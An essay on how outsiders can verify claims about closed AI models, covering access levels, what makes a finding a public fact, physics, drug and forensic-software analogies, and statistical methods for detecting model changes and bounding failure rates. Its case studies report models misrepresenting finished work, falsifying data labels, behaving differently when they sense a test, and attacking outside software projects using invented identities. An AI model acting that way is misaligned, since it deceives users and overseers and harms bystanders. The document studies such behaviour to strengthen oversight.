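# Third-party verification of AI models when developers have privileged access

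## Background: who can see what in an AI model

In third-party verification of an AI model, a person or organization outside the company that trained the model (the developer) checks a claim about it. The developer holds the files needed to run the model and usually publishes the first account of how it behaves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification narrowly, as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures a model's properties. A third-party verifier (many sources write "external evaluator") may do either.

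Third-party verification is hard because the most capable models are closed. A closed model runs on computers that the developer controls, and outsiders send it text and read what comes back. The developer has privileged access, which means it can also examine the model's internals, retrain it, compare it with earlier versions and look through the conversations people have had with it. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer's statements draw on insider knowledge but come from an interested party, while outsiders with no stake in the answer often lack the access they need to judge the risk.

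### The parts of a model and its surroundings

A language model is a program that computes a likely continuation of a text, one small piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights, typically billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it through further training, known as fine-tuning. Developers publish the weights of open-weight models and keep those of closed-weight models private. During training, a developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and can test them in sequence to see when an ability or unwanted behavior appeared.

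While processing an input, a model produces intermediate numbers called activations, which researchers study for information that never reaches the written answer. At each step it also assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought matters for questions of honesty because a false answer that follows a plan to mislead differs from one that follows confused reasoning. The OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the public cannot read the raw chain of thought of the models it examined.

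Outsiders reach a closed model through a consumer product such as ChatGPT or through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send inputs to the developer's servers and collect the outputs. Testing a model also requires a test setup, which some sources call a harness or scaffold. It consists of the software, tools, instructions and settings through which the model takes the test, and it can change the result a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI gave several models simulated office work with many openings for mistakes such as unauthorised purchases. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a bad outcome in 18.8% of cases, and in 8.0% when OpenAI added written instructions on when to stop and ask the user.

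A system card is a report that a developer writes and publishes about its own model, with test results and a description of the safeguards. For many claims about a closed model, it is the main public document. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026, the day it released the model, and amended it on three later dates that month.

### Four kinds of access

The terms for describing access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applied them to AI models and extended them.

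Black-box access lets a verifier send inputs and read outputs. This is enough for one test OpenAI ran on Astra, in which it asked questions that called for a web search, disabled the search tool, and counted how often the final answer failed to mention the problem. Any customer with some programming skill could build a similar test.

Gray-box access adds some internal signals, often the output probabilities, which let certain attacks take much less effort. Suppose a verifier repeatedly rewords a prompt to get a forbidden answer. If a new wording raises the chance of that answer from one in a million to one in a thousand, the probabilities show the improvement immediately. A verifier who sees only outputs might take a thousand samples without detecting it.

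A verifier with white-box access has the model's weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change in the input or the weights would alter the output), and can fine-tune the model. One test is to train the model briefly on dangerous tasks and see whether it quickly shows an ability that ordinary questioning never brought out. If it does, the ability was probably already there but dormant. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the verifier can run any such procedure on the model but cannot copy the weights.

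Outside-the-box access covers material surrounding the model, such as training data, code, documents and internal test results. A verifier who can search the training data can check whether it included the questions from a well-known test. If it did, a high score on that test may reflect memorization. Casper and colleagues say that even someone who holds the weights cannot do this sort of check.

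Sources define the levels of access differently, so "black-box access" can mean different things in different reports. Brundage and colleagues count the chain of thought as a gray-box signal and put training data under white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say that the chain of thought sometimes comes with black-box access. They report that external evaluators often get black-box access, for days rather than weeks, although there are proposals for fuller standard levels of access.

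*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access, which shows a verifier only a model's outputs, as the minimum for any audit, arguing in part that the outputs come from the real system and so reflect how it behaves in practice. This is true for a given input, but test inputs seldom resemble what users type. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests and 5.38% of real conversations. A model that can make the same distinction while taking a test may behave differently because of it, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Casper and colleagues add that there are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so a black-box verifier has to guess where failures lie.

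Developers have several reasons to grant so little access. Anyone who steals the weights has the whole product, but weaker access can also leak trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that output probabilities can let an outsider work out parts of a model's design, and that an evaluator who serves several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Sharing conversation logs can compromise users' privacy. Evaluators of dangerous abilities often need a version of the model that answers harmful requests, which a dishonest evaluator could use to plan a cyberattack. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that contracts, restricted interfaces and secure rooms can contain most of these risks. Brundage and colleagues, who argue for much deeper access than verifiers now have, still accept that many details should stay confidential.

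### One claim and who can examine it

OpenAI's system card reports two tests of whether GPT-6 Astra deceives its users. In coding tasks chosen to tempt a model into falsely reporting that work was finished or verified, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented what it had done about four times as often as Astra. In a test with a disabled search tool, Sol failed to mention the problem about ten times as often. These results support the claim that Astra deceives less than Sol under provocation, but give little support to the claim that it rarely deceives users in ordinary use. OpenAI warns that it selected the coding tasks to elicit dishonesty and does not expect the rates to match those in ordinary use.

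A member of the public can read the card and, once the model is released, try similar tasks. They cannot see the raw chain of thought or the real conversations needed to measure "rarely". WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to its release, is a partial substitute for those conversations. Williams and colleagues tested how well an outsider could use it to estimate rates of misbehaviour. For each of three newer models, they took 100,000 WildChat conversations, had the model write a new final reply to each, and used an automated grader to count several kinds of misbehaviour, including deception. The estimates differed from the rates in real use after release by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private conversations. Withholding the chain of thought from the grader raised the average error on the misalignment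 categories from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This result is better for outsiders than one might expect, but only OpenAI could have obtained it, because measuring each error requires a comparison with private traffic. An outsider who repeats the exercise on a new model gets an estimate but cannot tell how far off it is.

A contracted evaluator sees more, and sees it earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists what the company has supplied under non-disclosure agreements: early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and, for several organisations, the chain of thought. Apollo Research, which tests models for strategic deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read the chain of thought on two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000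 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. Because of this and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. An evaluator without access to the chain of thought would have had much less reason to doubt the falsification result.

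Government institutes have had comparable access. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise, and its methods included inventing identities to win the maintainers' trust. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited internet use more explicitly. The victims were simulated bystanders, not users, so the finding bears only indirectly on the claim. UK AISI could also see in the chain of thought that Astra often considered whether the whole environment was fake, but could not yet say how much this influenced its behavior.

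The developer can see the most. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour of any kind 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. A developer can also count what happens after release, which matters because forecasts can be very wrong. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4, an earlier model, would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2, which they could discover because they had roughly 700,000 real replies. At that rate, a tester drawing at random from the same traffic would need about 8,500 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and members of the public have no access to that traffic.

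### Confirming a result and testing anew

Testing by the developer is first-party testing, and testing by an outside body is third-party testing. The second term covers two quite different jobs, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, separates as confirmation and robustness. In confirmation the verifier examines the developer's own work. It may rerun the tests, review whether they measure what they should, or follow the reasoning from the results to the conclusion that the model is safe. In a robustness assessment the verifier brings its own methods and puts the claim to a different test. (The Forum lists a third function, in which outsiders lend a developer expertise or staff that it lacks.)

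Apollo's work on Astra was independent. OpenAI chose confirmation for gpt-oss, an open-weight model that a malicious user might be able to fine-tune into something dangerous. OpenAI had attempted this itself, at a scale that few outside the large developers could match, so it asked external assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks, and it changed the procedure in response. The weights were about to become public anyway, but the assessors lacked the computing infrastructure to do fine-tuning at that scale.

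Testing a model independently and checking the original records catch different errors. In their forecasting study, Williams and colleagues first recorded one model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies, when the measured figure was 267.7. They found and corrected the mistake themselves, though the correction made their method look worse. An independent test of the model would probably not have exposed it, since results can differ between tests for many reasons other than error. Only someone with the original records could have caught it. The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledges that a review of methods cannot detect faults in how a test was run. For example, OpenAI revised the scores on a set of medical tests in the Astra card nineteen days after publication because it had misconfigured the tests.

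A confirming verifier starts from the questions the developer chose to ask. OpenAI's two deception tests concerned what a model tells its user, but the false identities were discovered in an exercise that UK AISI designed itself, about people who were not using the model.

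## What makes a finding a public fact

OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and counted 34 flags for serious misbehavior. Anyone can read that count, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it without the company's help, because the tasks were internal work. Arguments about what the public knows about closed models often confuse two meanings of a "public" finding, one that anyone can read and one that anyone can check.

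### Three meanings of "public"

A claim is public in the weakest sense when someone has announced it. It is public in a stronger sense when other people can check it, by examining the evidence or producing their own. It is public in the strongest sense when they have checked it and it has held up. Plenty of published science could be checked but never has been. The philosopher John Hardwig observes in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that scientists do not repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and something about it looks wrong.

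Whether a finding is true is a separate question from whether it is public. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (Junk and Lyons, 2020) includes a result that other groups replicated but that was incorrect. A claim can also be true without being public in any sense. For years, some people at Volkswagen knew that the company's diesel cars were rigged to pass emissions tests, while its customers had no idea.

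A claim is a public fact, as the term is used here, if competent people with no stake in it can check it by shared methods, without relying on the word of an interested party. It is an attested claim if the public accepts it on the word of a named party who has seen the evidence. Because a public fact only has to be checkable, a false claim can count as one until someone tests it. This is odd but seems tolerable. If an actual check were required, a claim's status would depend on whether someone had time to do one, and a developer's honesty depends at least as much on whether others could expose a false claim as on whether they already have.

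### Witnesses, tests and trust

Around 1660, few people had access to the kind of equipment Robert Boyle used in his experiments. His air pump, a machine for drawing the air out of a glass vessel, was expensive, prone to leaks and hard to operate. In *Pump and Circumstance*, the historian Steven Shapin (1984) could trace at most seven such pumps in the decade after the invention. Boyle wanted his results to count as "matters of fact", the one kind of knowledge about nature that he thought deserved practical certainty, and he accepted that what one man saw alone did not qualify. According to *Seeing and Believing*, a chapter by Shapin and Simon Schaffer, an experience could become a matter of fact only if it was shared by many people, and in principle by everyone.

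So Boyle sought more witnesses. Experimenters worked the pump in the Royal Society's ordinary meeting rooms, and Boyle's collaborator Robert Hooke drew up rules under which some of those present would sign the record. Boyle named three mathematicians who had watched the trial that mattered most to him. He also published instructions for repeating the experiments, but after five or six years he had heard of only one or two other working pumps. Most people therefore knew the results only from reading about them. Boyle described his apparatus and trials at great length, including the failures, so that readers could picture the scene almost as if they had been there. Shapin calls this "virtual witnessing" and considers it Boyle's most powerful method because it could create an unlimited number of witnesses.

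A system card resembles one of Boyle's reports. The Astra card includes results that reflect poorly on OpenAI, which gives readers some reason to believe the rest. But Shapin points out that replication was preferable because it removed the need for testimony, and that no report can list every circumstance that might affect an experiment. Even a very candid author chooses what to leave out, so a virtual witness still has to rely on the author's word.

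Karl Popper set a stricter standard, calling an experience public "if everybody who takes the trouble can repeat it". The passage is from *The Open Society and Its Enemies* and is reproduced in idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016). He thought objectivity comes from the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists", who treat a confident claim as a challenge, and has little to do with how impartial any one scientist tries to be. He required that a claim be open to testing, but not that anyone had already tested it, since testing has to stop somewhere. He would not accept an effect as a discovery if the discoverer could give no instructions for reproducing it. OpenAI's figure of 34 flags does not easily meet this standard. The company can describe its procedure in full, but an outsider still could not follow it, because it requires a set of tasks that only OpenAI has.

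*The Normative Structure of Science*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1942), suggests why it matters that someone could check a finding, even if usually nobody does. Merton describes four norms that scientists hold one another to: judging claims by impersonal criteria, treating findings as common property, acting disinterestedly, and withholding belief until they have examined the evidence ("organized skepticism"). He saw no good evidence that scientists are unusually honest. He thought fraud was rare because other experts can verify a scientist's results, which makes cheating risky. He expected more trouble where experts deal mainly with lay people, who cannot tell a sound claim from a spurious one.

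Merton's belief that fraud is almost absent from science looks optimistic today. His explanation has held up better, and it applies uncomfortably well to a developer that describes a closed model to customers. Merton also anticipated the conflict with property rights. He calls secrecy the antithesis of the norm of sharing, but he quotes an American court ruling that an inventor may keep an invention from the public entirely. A developer can likewise be within its rights as an owner when it withholds its weights, even though scientists would hold such secrecy against a colleague.

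Looking at the data may not settle a question either. The philosopher Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), argues that data bear on a hypothesis only through background assumptions, so the same data can support different hypotheses in different contexts. For example, Apollo Research found that Astra seldom falsified data labels. This is evidence of good character if one assumes that the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, but very weak evidence if one assumes that it behaves better under observation.

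For Longino, the remedy is criticism from people with different points of view, and she sets four conditions on a community whose agreement deserves the name of knowledge:

- It has publicly recognized forums for criticizing evidence, methods and assumptions.
- Its beliefs change over time in response to that criticism.
- It has publicly recognized standards to which critics can appeal.
- Its members have equality of intellectual authority, so that a consensus does not result from political or economic power or from shutting out dissenters.

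Discussion of closed models meets the first two conditions reasonably well. Critics publish freely, and OpenAI has corrected the Astra card after release. Common standards exist in part. The discussion fails the last condition, because a developer and its critic do not argue as equals when the developer can answer every objection with evidence the critic is not allowed to see. Longino does not ask that everyone have the same say regardless of training, so her rule would let a developer turn people away for incompetence, but not because they might disagree.

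Hardwig thinks that someone who believed only what they could verify would end up with crude and poorly tested beliefs. His main example is a physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors, which reported 47 sightings of short-lived "charm" particles. Physicists spent about 50 person-years preparing the equipment and another 50 collecting the data, and one of five groups then spent about 60 more on its share of the analysis. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in their own paper, so if anyone knows the result, they know it partly by trusting colleagues.

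Hardwig holds that one person can have good reason to believe a claim by having good reason to think that someone else has good reason to believe it. He leaves open whether the first person then knows the claim or only the community does. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel 2014) takes up the same cases and proposes a way that trust can ground knowledge. Either way, calling a claim "attested" is not a criticism, since it may be rational to believe it.

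But Hardwig adds two qualifications. A chain of trust has to end with someone who holds the evidence, and a lay person may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome. He says bias does less harm among peers, because they can test a colleague's argument and detect the bias. A developer that reports on its own closed model is an expert with an interest in the outcome, and its audience cannot test its argument. This is close to the case that Hardwig excludes from his defense of trust, which otherwise covers a great deal of science.

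### The argument

With these accounts in hand, the case against treating many developers' claims as public facts is short:

1. A public fact must be checkable by competent people with no stake in it.
2. Only the developer and those it admits can check many claims about closed models.
3. So these claims are attested claims and not public facts.

The argument as it stands has a gap. If a developer admits a competent evaluator with no stake in the result, that evaluator can check the claim, and the claim seems to pass the test in line 1. To close the gap, the requirement has to cover competent people in general, not just those the developer chooses to admit. Popper's "everybody who takes the trouble" supports that reading, as does Longino's rule against exclusion by economic power.

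The conclusion has a smaller problem. If the public has no good reason to accept a claim on anyone's word, the claim is not a public fact, but it is hardly an attested claim either, so "attested at best" would be more accurate.

### Physics experiments that outsiders cannot repeat

If a public fact must be open to checking by competent people in general, some of the best results in physics may not qualify. Physicists discovered the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the field that gives other particles mass, at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The LHC is an underground ring of magnets 27 kilometers around at the European laboratory CERN, and no outsider is going to build another one to check the discovery.

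Released data do not remove the dependence entirely. Junk and Lyons explain that protons collide inside each of the two largest detectors about a billion times a second, while the recording system can save at most a thousand of those events. Software picks the interesting ones and the rest are gone for good. A physicist who downloads the data is therefore working with about one collision in a million, which the experimenters' own software selected. (The experimenters do study how well the selection works and correct for it.)

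So either the Higgs boson is not a public fact, or the requirement is too strict. Physicists have a fairly good reply, which is that two rival LHC collaborations, ATLAS and CMS, both found the Higgs in 2012. Each has more than 3,000 physicists and its own detector. *Designing for Reproducibility* (2019), a study of research practice at CERN, notes that the LHC teams work mostly independently so that they can verify findings, and that ATLAS and CMS compete because their goals are so similar. Universities employ many of the physicists, so a collaboration cannot simply fire members who dissent, as nearly all AI developers can with their safety staff.

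The reply changes the requirement slightly. A rival team does have a stake, because it would like to prove the other team wrong. The requirement seems to be that at least some of the people who can check a claim would not lose if it failed, so "no stake in the claim being true" is more accurate than "no stake".

The mass of the W boson, a particle that carries one of the fundamental forces, gives an idea of how well rivals can check a finding. In 2022 the CDF collaboration used old data from the Tevatron collider near Chicago to publish the most precise measurement yet, 80,433.5 MeV with an uncertainty of 9.4 MeV. (The MeV is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass.) *Status of the W boson mass* (2025) puts this 7.2 standard deviations from the accepted theory's prediction, if CDF's stated uncertainty is right. Physicists wrote many papers proposing new laws of nature to explain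 the gap.

Other physicists measured the mass again. The CMS Collaboration (2024), in *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment*, gives the disagreement over CDF's value as its reason for wanting an independent measurement, which it based on more than 100 million W boson decays in its own detector. The results now look like this:

| Experiment | W boson mass (MeV) | Uncertainty |
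|---|---|---|
| CDF | 80,433.5 | 9.4 |
| D0 | 80,375 | 23 |
| ATLAS | 80,360 | 16 |
| CMS | 80,360 | 10 |
| LHCb | 80,354 | 31 |

The CDF and CMS measurements differ by less than a tenth of a percent, but that is more than five times their combined uncertainty if their errors are independent. The other three experiments' results agree with CMS's. Nobody needed CDF's permission to discover this disagreement, which made CDF's result much weaker evidence for new physics.

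The rivals could not find the mistake, if there is one. *Status of the W boson mass* traces the difference between CDF's new value and its earlier one mainly to a single type of decay, and suggests that only new measurements or an independent reanalysis of the CDF data might resolve it. The Tevatron shut down in 2011, so nobody can collect more data of the same kind. So even in a field with excellent rivals, working out why a result is odd may require the original records.

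Closed models fit this pattern badly, because of restricted access more than cost. The W boson is the same everywhere, so any team with a good enough detector can measure it. GPT-6 Astra belongs to OpenAI, and a rival developer can test it only through whatever access OpenAI sells or grants. The rival has the skill, the computers and a strong incentive to find faults, but training its own model would produce a different one. Rival developers can therefore check claims about outputs that any customer can obtain roughly as well as rival physicists can check each other's results, but they can do much less to check claims about the training data or the model's internals.

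General claims are easier for outsiders to verify than claims about one model. If OpenAI says that a certain way of training reduces deception in language models, another developer can test this on its own models. But testing a claim that the method reduced deception in Astra by a given amount requires access to Astra. The physics example is therefore consistent with the amended requirement, and it helps distinguish the claims that can meet it from those that cannot.

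### Admitted verifiers as witnesses

The other premise is open to objection because it treats "the developer and those it admits" as one group, though Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute are separate from OpenAI. If they report what they saw, perhaps they stand in for the public, as the mathematicians who watched Boyle's air pump experiments did for readers who could not be there.

Boyle chose his own witnesses, as a modern developer does. He thought a witness needed to know the subject and report faithfully. He also wanted more than one witness, and compared his practice with the criminal courts, where two witnesses might be enough to convict a murderer but one was not. His argument depends on several people agreeing about the same event, which has seldom happened in outside tests of Astra. Apollo and the UK institute ran different experiments, so each is a single witness to its own,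 and neither can confirm the other's findings.

Hardwig's chain of trust is useful for judging how much such a witness adds. If a verifier runs its own tests on the model, the chain ends with the verifier, who has no product to sell, so the public has much better reason to believe the result than the developer's word alone would give. If the verifier only reads the developer's summary and finds it plausible, the chain still ends with the developer.

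So admitted verifiers do weaken the premise. An outsider who runs the tests breaks the developer's monopoly on the evidence, although whether an evaluator who works inside a company can stay independent of it is a further question. The claim remains an attested one, because everybody else must take the verifier's word, and Boyle's readers were in the same position. (For some narrow claims, cryptographic proof might one day replace the witness.)

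How far a finding about a closed model falls short of being a public fact depends mostly on who controls access to the model. Astronomers share a small number of large telescopes, and most will never use any particular one. But a skeptical astronomer can apply for time, and the people who decide are not the ones whose result is in doubt. If any competent body could apply to examine a closed model on published terms, and someone other than the developer ruled on applications, most of the objection to calling the findings public facts would go away, even if few ever applied. When the developer decides, a critic who doubts the first verifier can get a second check only if the developer agrees.

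### Three disputes over withheld evidence

Versions of this dispute have arisen in medicine, car manufacturing and criminal justice, and they point to different answers on whether outsiders need privileged access.

Tamiflu is a flu drug sold by the Swiss company Roche. In the 2000s governments spent billions of dollars stockpiling it and similar drugs, partly because they believed it prevented serious complications. Much of the evidence for this came from a 2003 paper that pooled ten trials sponsored by Roche, eight of which had never appeared in full in a journal. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, had relied on this paper. In 2009 a Japanese pediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out the problem, and Cochrane's reviewers tried to get the data. The paper's academic authors referred them to Roche, which offered data if they signed a confidentiality agreement. The reviewers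 refused, and they did not get the full trial reports until 2013.

Their new review came out in 2014. Across 20 trials, they found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3, but they found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. The published papers had already reported the shorter symptoms, but only the full reports showed how weak the evidence on hospital admissions was. In principle someone could have run new trials, as in the W boson case, but that would have taken years and would not have revealed what Roche's own trials had found. Checking that claim required access to the records. The original paper was peer-reviewed and had named academic authors, which many people would have accepted as independent confirmation.

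Access did not end the argument. In 2015 another group reported in *The Lancet* that Tamiflu did reduce complications and hospital admissions among people with confirmed influenza. Roche had supplied the group's data on individual patients and indirectly funded its work. Part of the disagreement is about whether to count everyone who took part in the trials or only those who turned out to have the virus. This is the sort of background assumption that Longino has in mind. By 2015 outsiders could at least see what the two sides disagreed about.

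The Volkswagen case suggests the opposite. The company's diesel cars passed the official American emissions test, which takes place on rollers in a laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars around California with portable measuring equipment. In their 2014 results, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed around or below the limit. Both Volkswagens met the standard in the laboratory because their software detected the official test, using signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only then.

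The university's team refuted Volkswagen's claim that its cars were clean without privileged access to the company's code. They needed the freedom to use an ordinary car in conditions that the manufacturer had not prepared for. Repeating the official test, despite its formal authority, would have made the false claim look stronger. Repeated tests could mislead in the same way when an AI model can tell a test from real use.

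The road tests showed that two cars polluted far too much, but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year, and admitted to the cheating software in September 2015, when American regulators were threatening to withhold approval of its diesels for the next year. A few bad drives are enough to refute a claim of compliance, but the BMW's good drives could not prove that it would comply on every road. A customer who tests a closed model through an API is in a similar position. The customer's task is harder, though, because the model never leaves the developer's computers and the developer can change it between tests. The customer can refute "it never does this" with one clear example, but "it rarely does this" is much harder to refute from outside and even harder to confirm.

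Forensic software raises a question closer to the one about AI, because the dispute is over a program's internals. When a DNA sample from a crime scene contains material from several people, laboratories use software to calculate how strongly it points to a particular suspect. Some makers of these programs treat the code as a trade secret. Cybergenetics, which sells a program called TrueAllele, has argued that a court does not need the code because anyone can test the program on samples whose contributors are already known. This is a serious argument, and in effect a defense of black-box access. In 2015 a California appeals court declined to order disclosure of the code, but in 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered in *State v. Pickett* that the defense's experts receive it under a protective order. Cybergenetics had previously offered to let an expert read the code under supervision, on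 the company's own terms.

The best evidence against relying on outside testing alone comes from New York City, where the medical examiner's office had written its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. In 2016 a federal judge made the office give the code to the defense in a criminal case. The defense's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a function that dropped some of the data from the calculation, which users of the program would not necessarily have known. The laboratory had tested the program before using it in casework and stood by the results. It is hard to say how much the function mattered in practice, but it could change the strength of the evidence against a defendant, and it was discovered only when someone read the code.

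In that case, finding the function took one competent reader with access to the code. But Adams had read the code under a court order that kept it confidential, so his finding was not public, and other defendants whom the same program had helped to convict could not use it. In 2017 the news organization ProPublica asked the judge to lift the order. The judge agreed, and ProPublica posted the code online.

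## Which claims about a model outsiders can check

Engineers discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions by driving the cars, but nobody found the function in New York's DNA software until someone read the code. Much of the difference comes from the type of claim in dispute. Anyone who can use a machine can often check claims about its output, but checking claims about how it works inside or how its makers built it may require much more access. AI models are similar. The table lists six types of claim and what an outsider with black-box access, such as a paying API customer, can learn about each.

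| Type of claim | Example | What black-box testing can show |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The API serves the model in the system card | Whether the outputs differ from a sample the tester already holds |
| Frequency | It invents a source in fewer than 1 in 10,000 replies | An upper bound on the rate, for prompts like those tested |
| Capability | It cannot break into a well-defended network | That it can, but not that it cannot |
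| Untested conditions | It behaves the same when nobody is testing it | Counterexamples only |
| Internal workings | It has no hidden goal | Very little |
| Training history | Its training data contained no pirated novels | Sometimes that a text was there, but not that it was absent |

### Whether it is the same model

A test result supports a claim about a model only if the test was run on that model. In April 2025 Meta released the weights of a model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score that put it second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. But the score came from an "experimental" variant that Meta had tuned for conversation and whose weights it did not release. Meta's announcement mentioned this, though not prominently, and LMArena complained that the company should have made it clearer. The downloadable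 version came 32nd when LMArena added it.

LMArena could discover the gap because it could run the released weights itself. With a closed model, the developer decides what runs under a given name. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A month later, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint, also called Mythos Preview, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete a simulated network attack called Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

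Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, as the blogger thezvi explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A customer who tests Fable tests the model and its safeguards together.

Evaluators who work before release face a different problem, because the developer may change the model after they finish. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, examined an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released version. UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its findings seemed to hold for the final model, which an evaluator can do only if it has access to both versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 mixes results from different versions. Most come from the released model, but many of the tests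 of dangerous abilities report whichever snapshot scored highest. This policy is cautious, but it means that an outsider's lower score on the public model does not refute the reported score.

Outside results also don't automatically carry over to the next version of a model. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. At that point the institute had published findings only on the model's predecessors.

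Developers also withdraw old models. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users of Codex, a model that writes code, three days' notice that it would end access. Researchers had used Codex in about a hundred academic papers, and nobody outside the company could have repeated their experiments. After researchers protested, OpenAI kept the model available to them. Any customer may be able to check a claim about a closed model while it is available, but once it is retired, people have to rely on whatever records the testers kept.

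Many developers now offer dated versions of a model through their APIs so that customers can keep using the same one, but customers have only the developer's word that it has not changed. The company running an API can fine-tune the model, alter the serving software, or store the weights with fewer digits (quantization), which saves money and may make the answers worse. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes how a customer can detect such changes from outputs alone.

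The customer collects two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from a reference model and one from the API, and measures how similar any two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same piece of text. The test then combines three averages:

distance = (similarity within the reference answers) + (similarity within the API's answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two sets)

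If both sets come from the same model, answers from one set resemble answers from the other as much as they resemble the rest of their own set, and the distance is close to zero. To see how large a distance chance could produce, the customer can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recompute the distance each time. A real difference should give a larger distance than nearly all of the shuffles.

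In simulations with about 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test typically detected a real change about three times in four (median power 77.4%). It usually detected fine-tuning, even after a few dozen training steps on unrelated material, but was much worse at detecting a mild form of rounding. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did.

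Passing the test proves much less than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial "shadow" services that resell access to well-known models, used the same method and found that one reseller's supposed GPT-5 gave statistically different answers from the official one. It warns that a pass does not certify a service as honest, since the test covers only the answers sampled. A dishonest service could also use the genuine model for prompts that look like an audit and a cheaper one for everything else.

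For Llama, the reference sample came from weights that anyone could download. No such reference exists for a closed model. A customer can detect a silent update by comparing answers saved on release day with answers from a month later, but cannot tell whether the release-day model was the one the developer tested for its system card. The developer could help by publishing a large sample of outputs from its tests for comparison, but people would still have to trust that the sample came from the model it tested.

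Outsiders can also misread a change they detect. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". The test was therefore strong evidence that the model's behavior had changed, but very weak evidence that it had lost an ability.

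### How often something happens

Suppose a developer claims that its model hardly ever invents a legal citation, and a customer runs n tests without seeing it happen. The true rate could still be above zero. Call it p. If the trials are independent, each one is clean with probability 1 − p, and all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. A high value of p would make a clean run very unlikely. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the value of p for which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

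(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n (the rule of three).

For 10,000 clean trials, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. If people use the model a million times a day, that allows up to 300 failures a day, so the test cannot distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails 200 times a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the customer would need 3 million clean trials. At a cent each, these would cost $30,000, which a newspaper or a university could afford but most customers could not.

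Even a few observed failures raise the upper bound on a model's failure rate. When the rules were explicit, UK AISI saw GPT-6 Astra attack software projects outside its exercise in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. The 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 1.3%.

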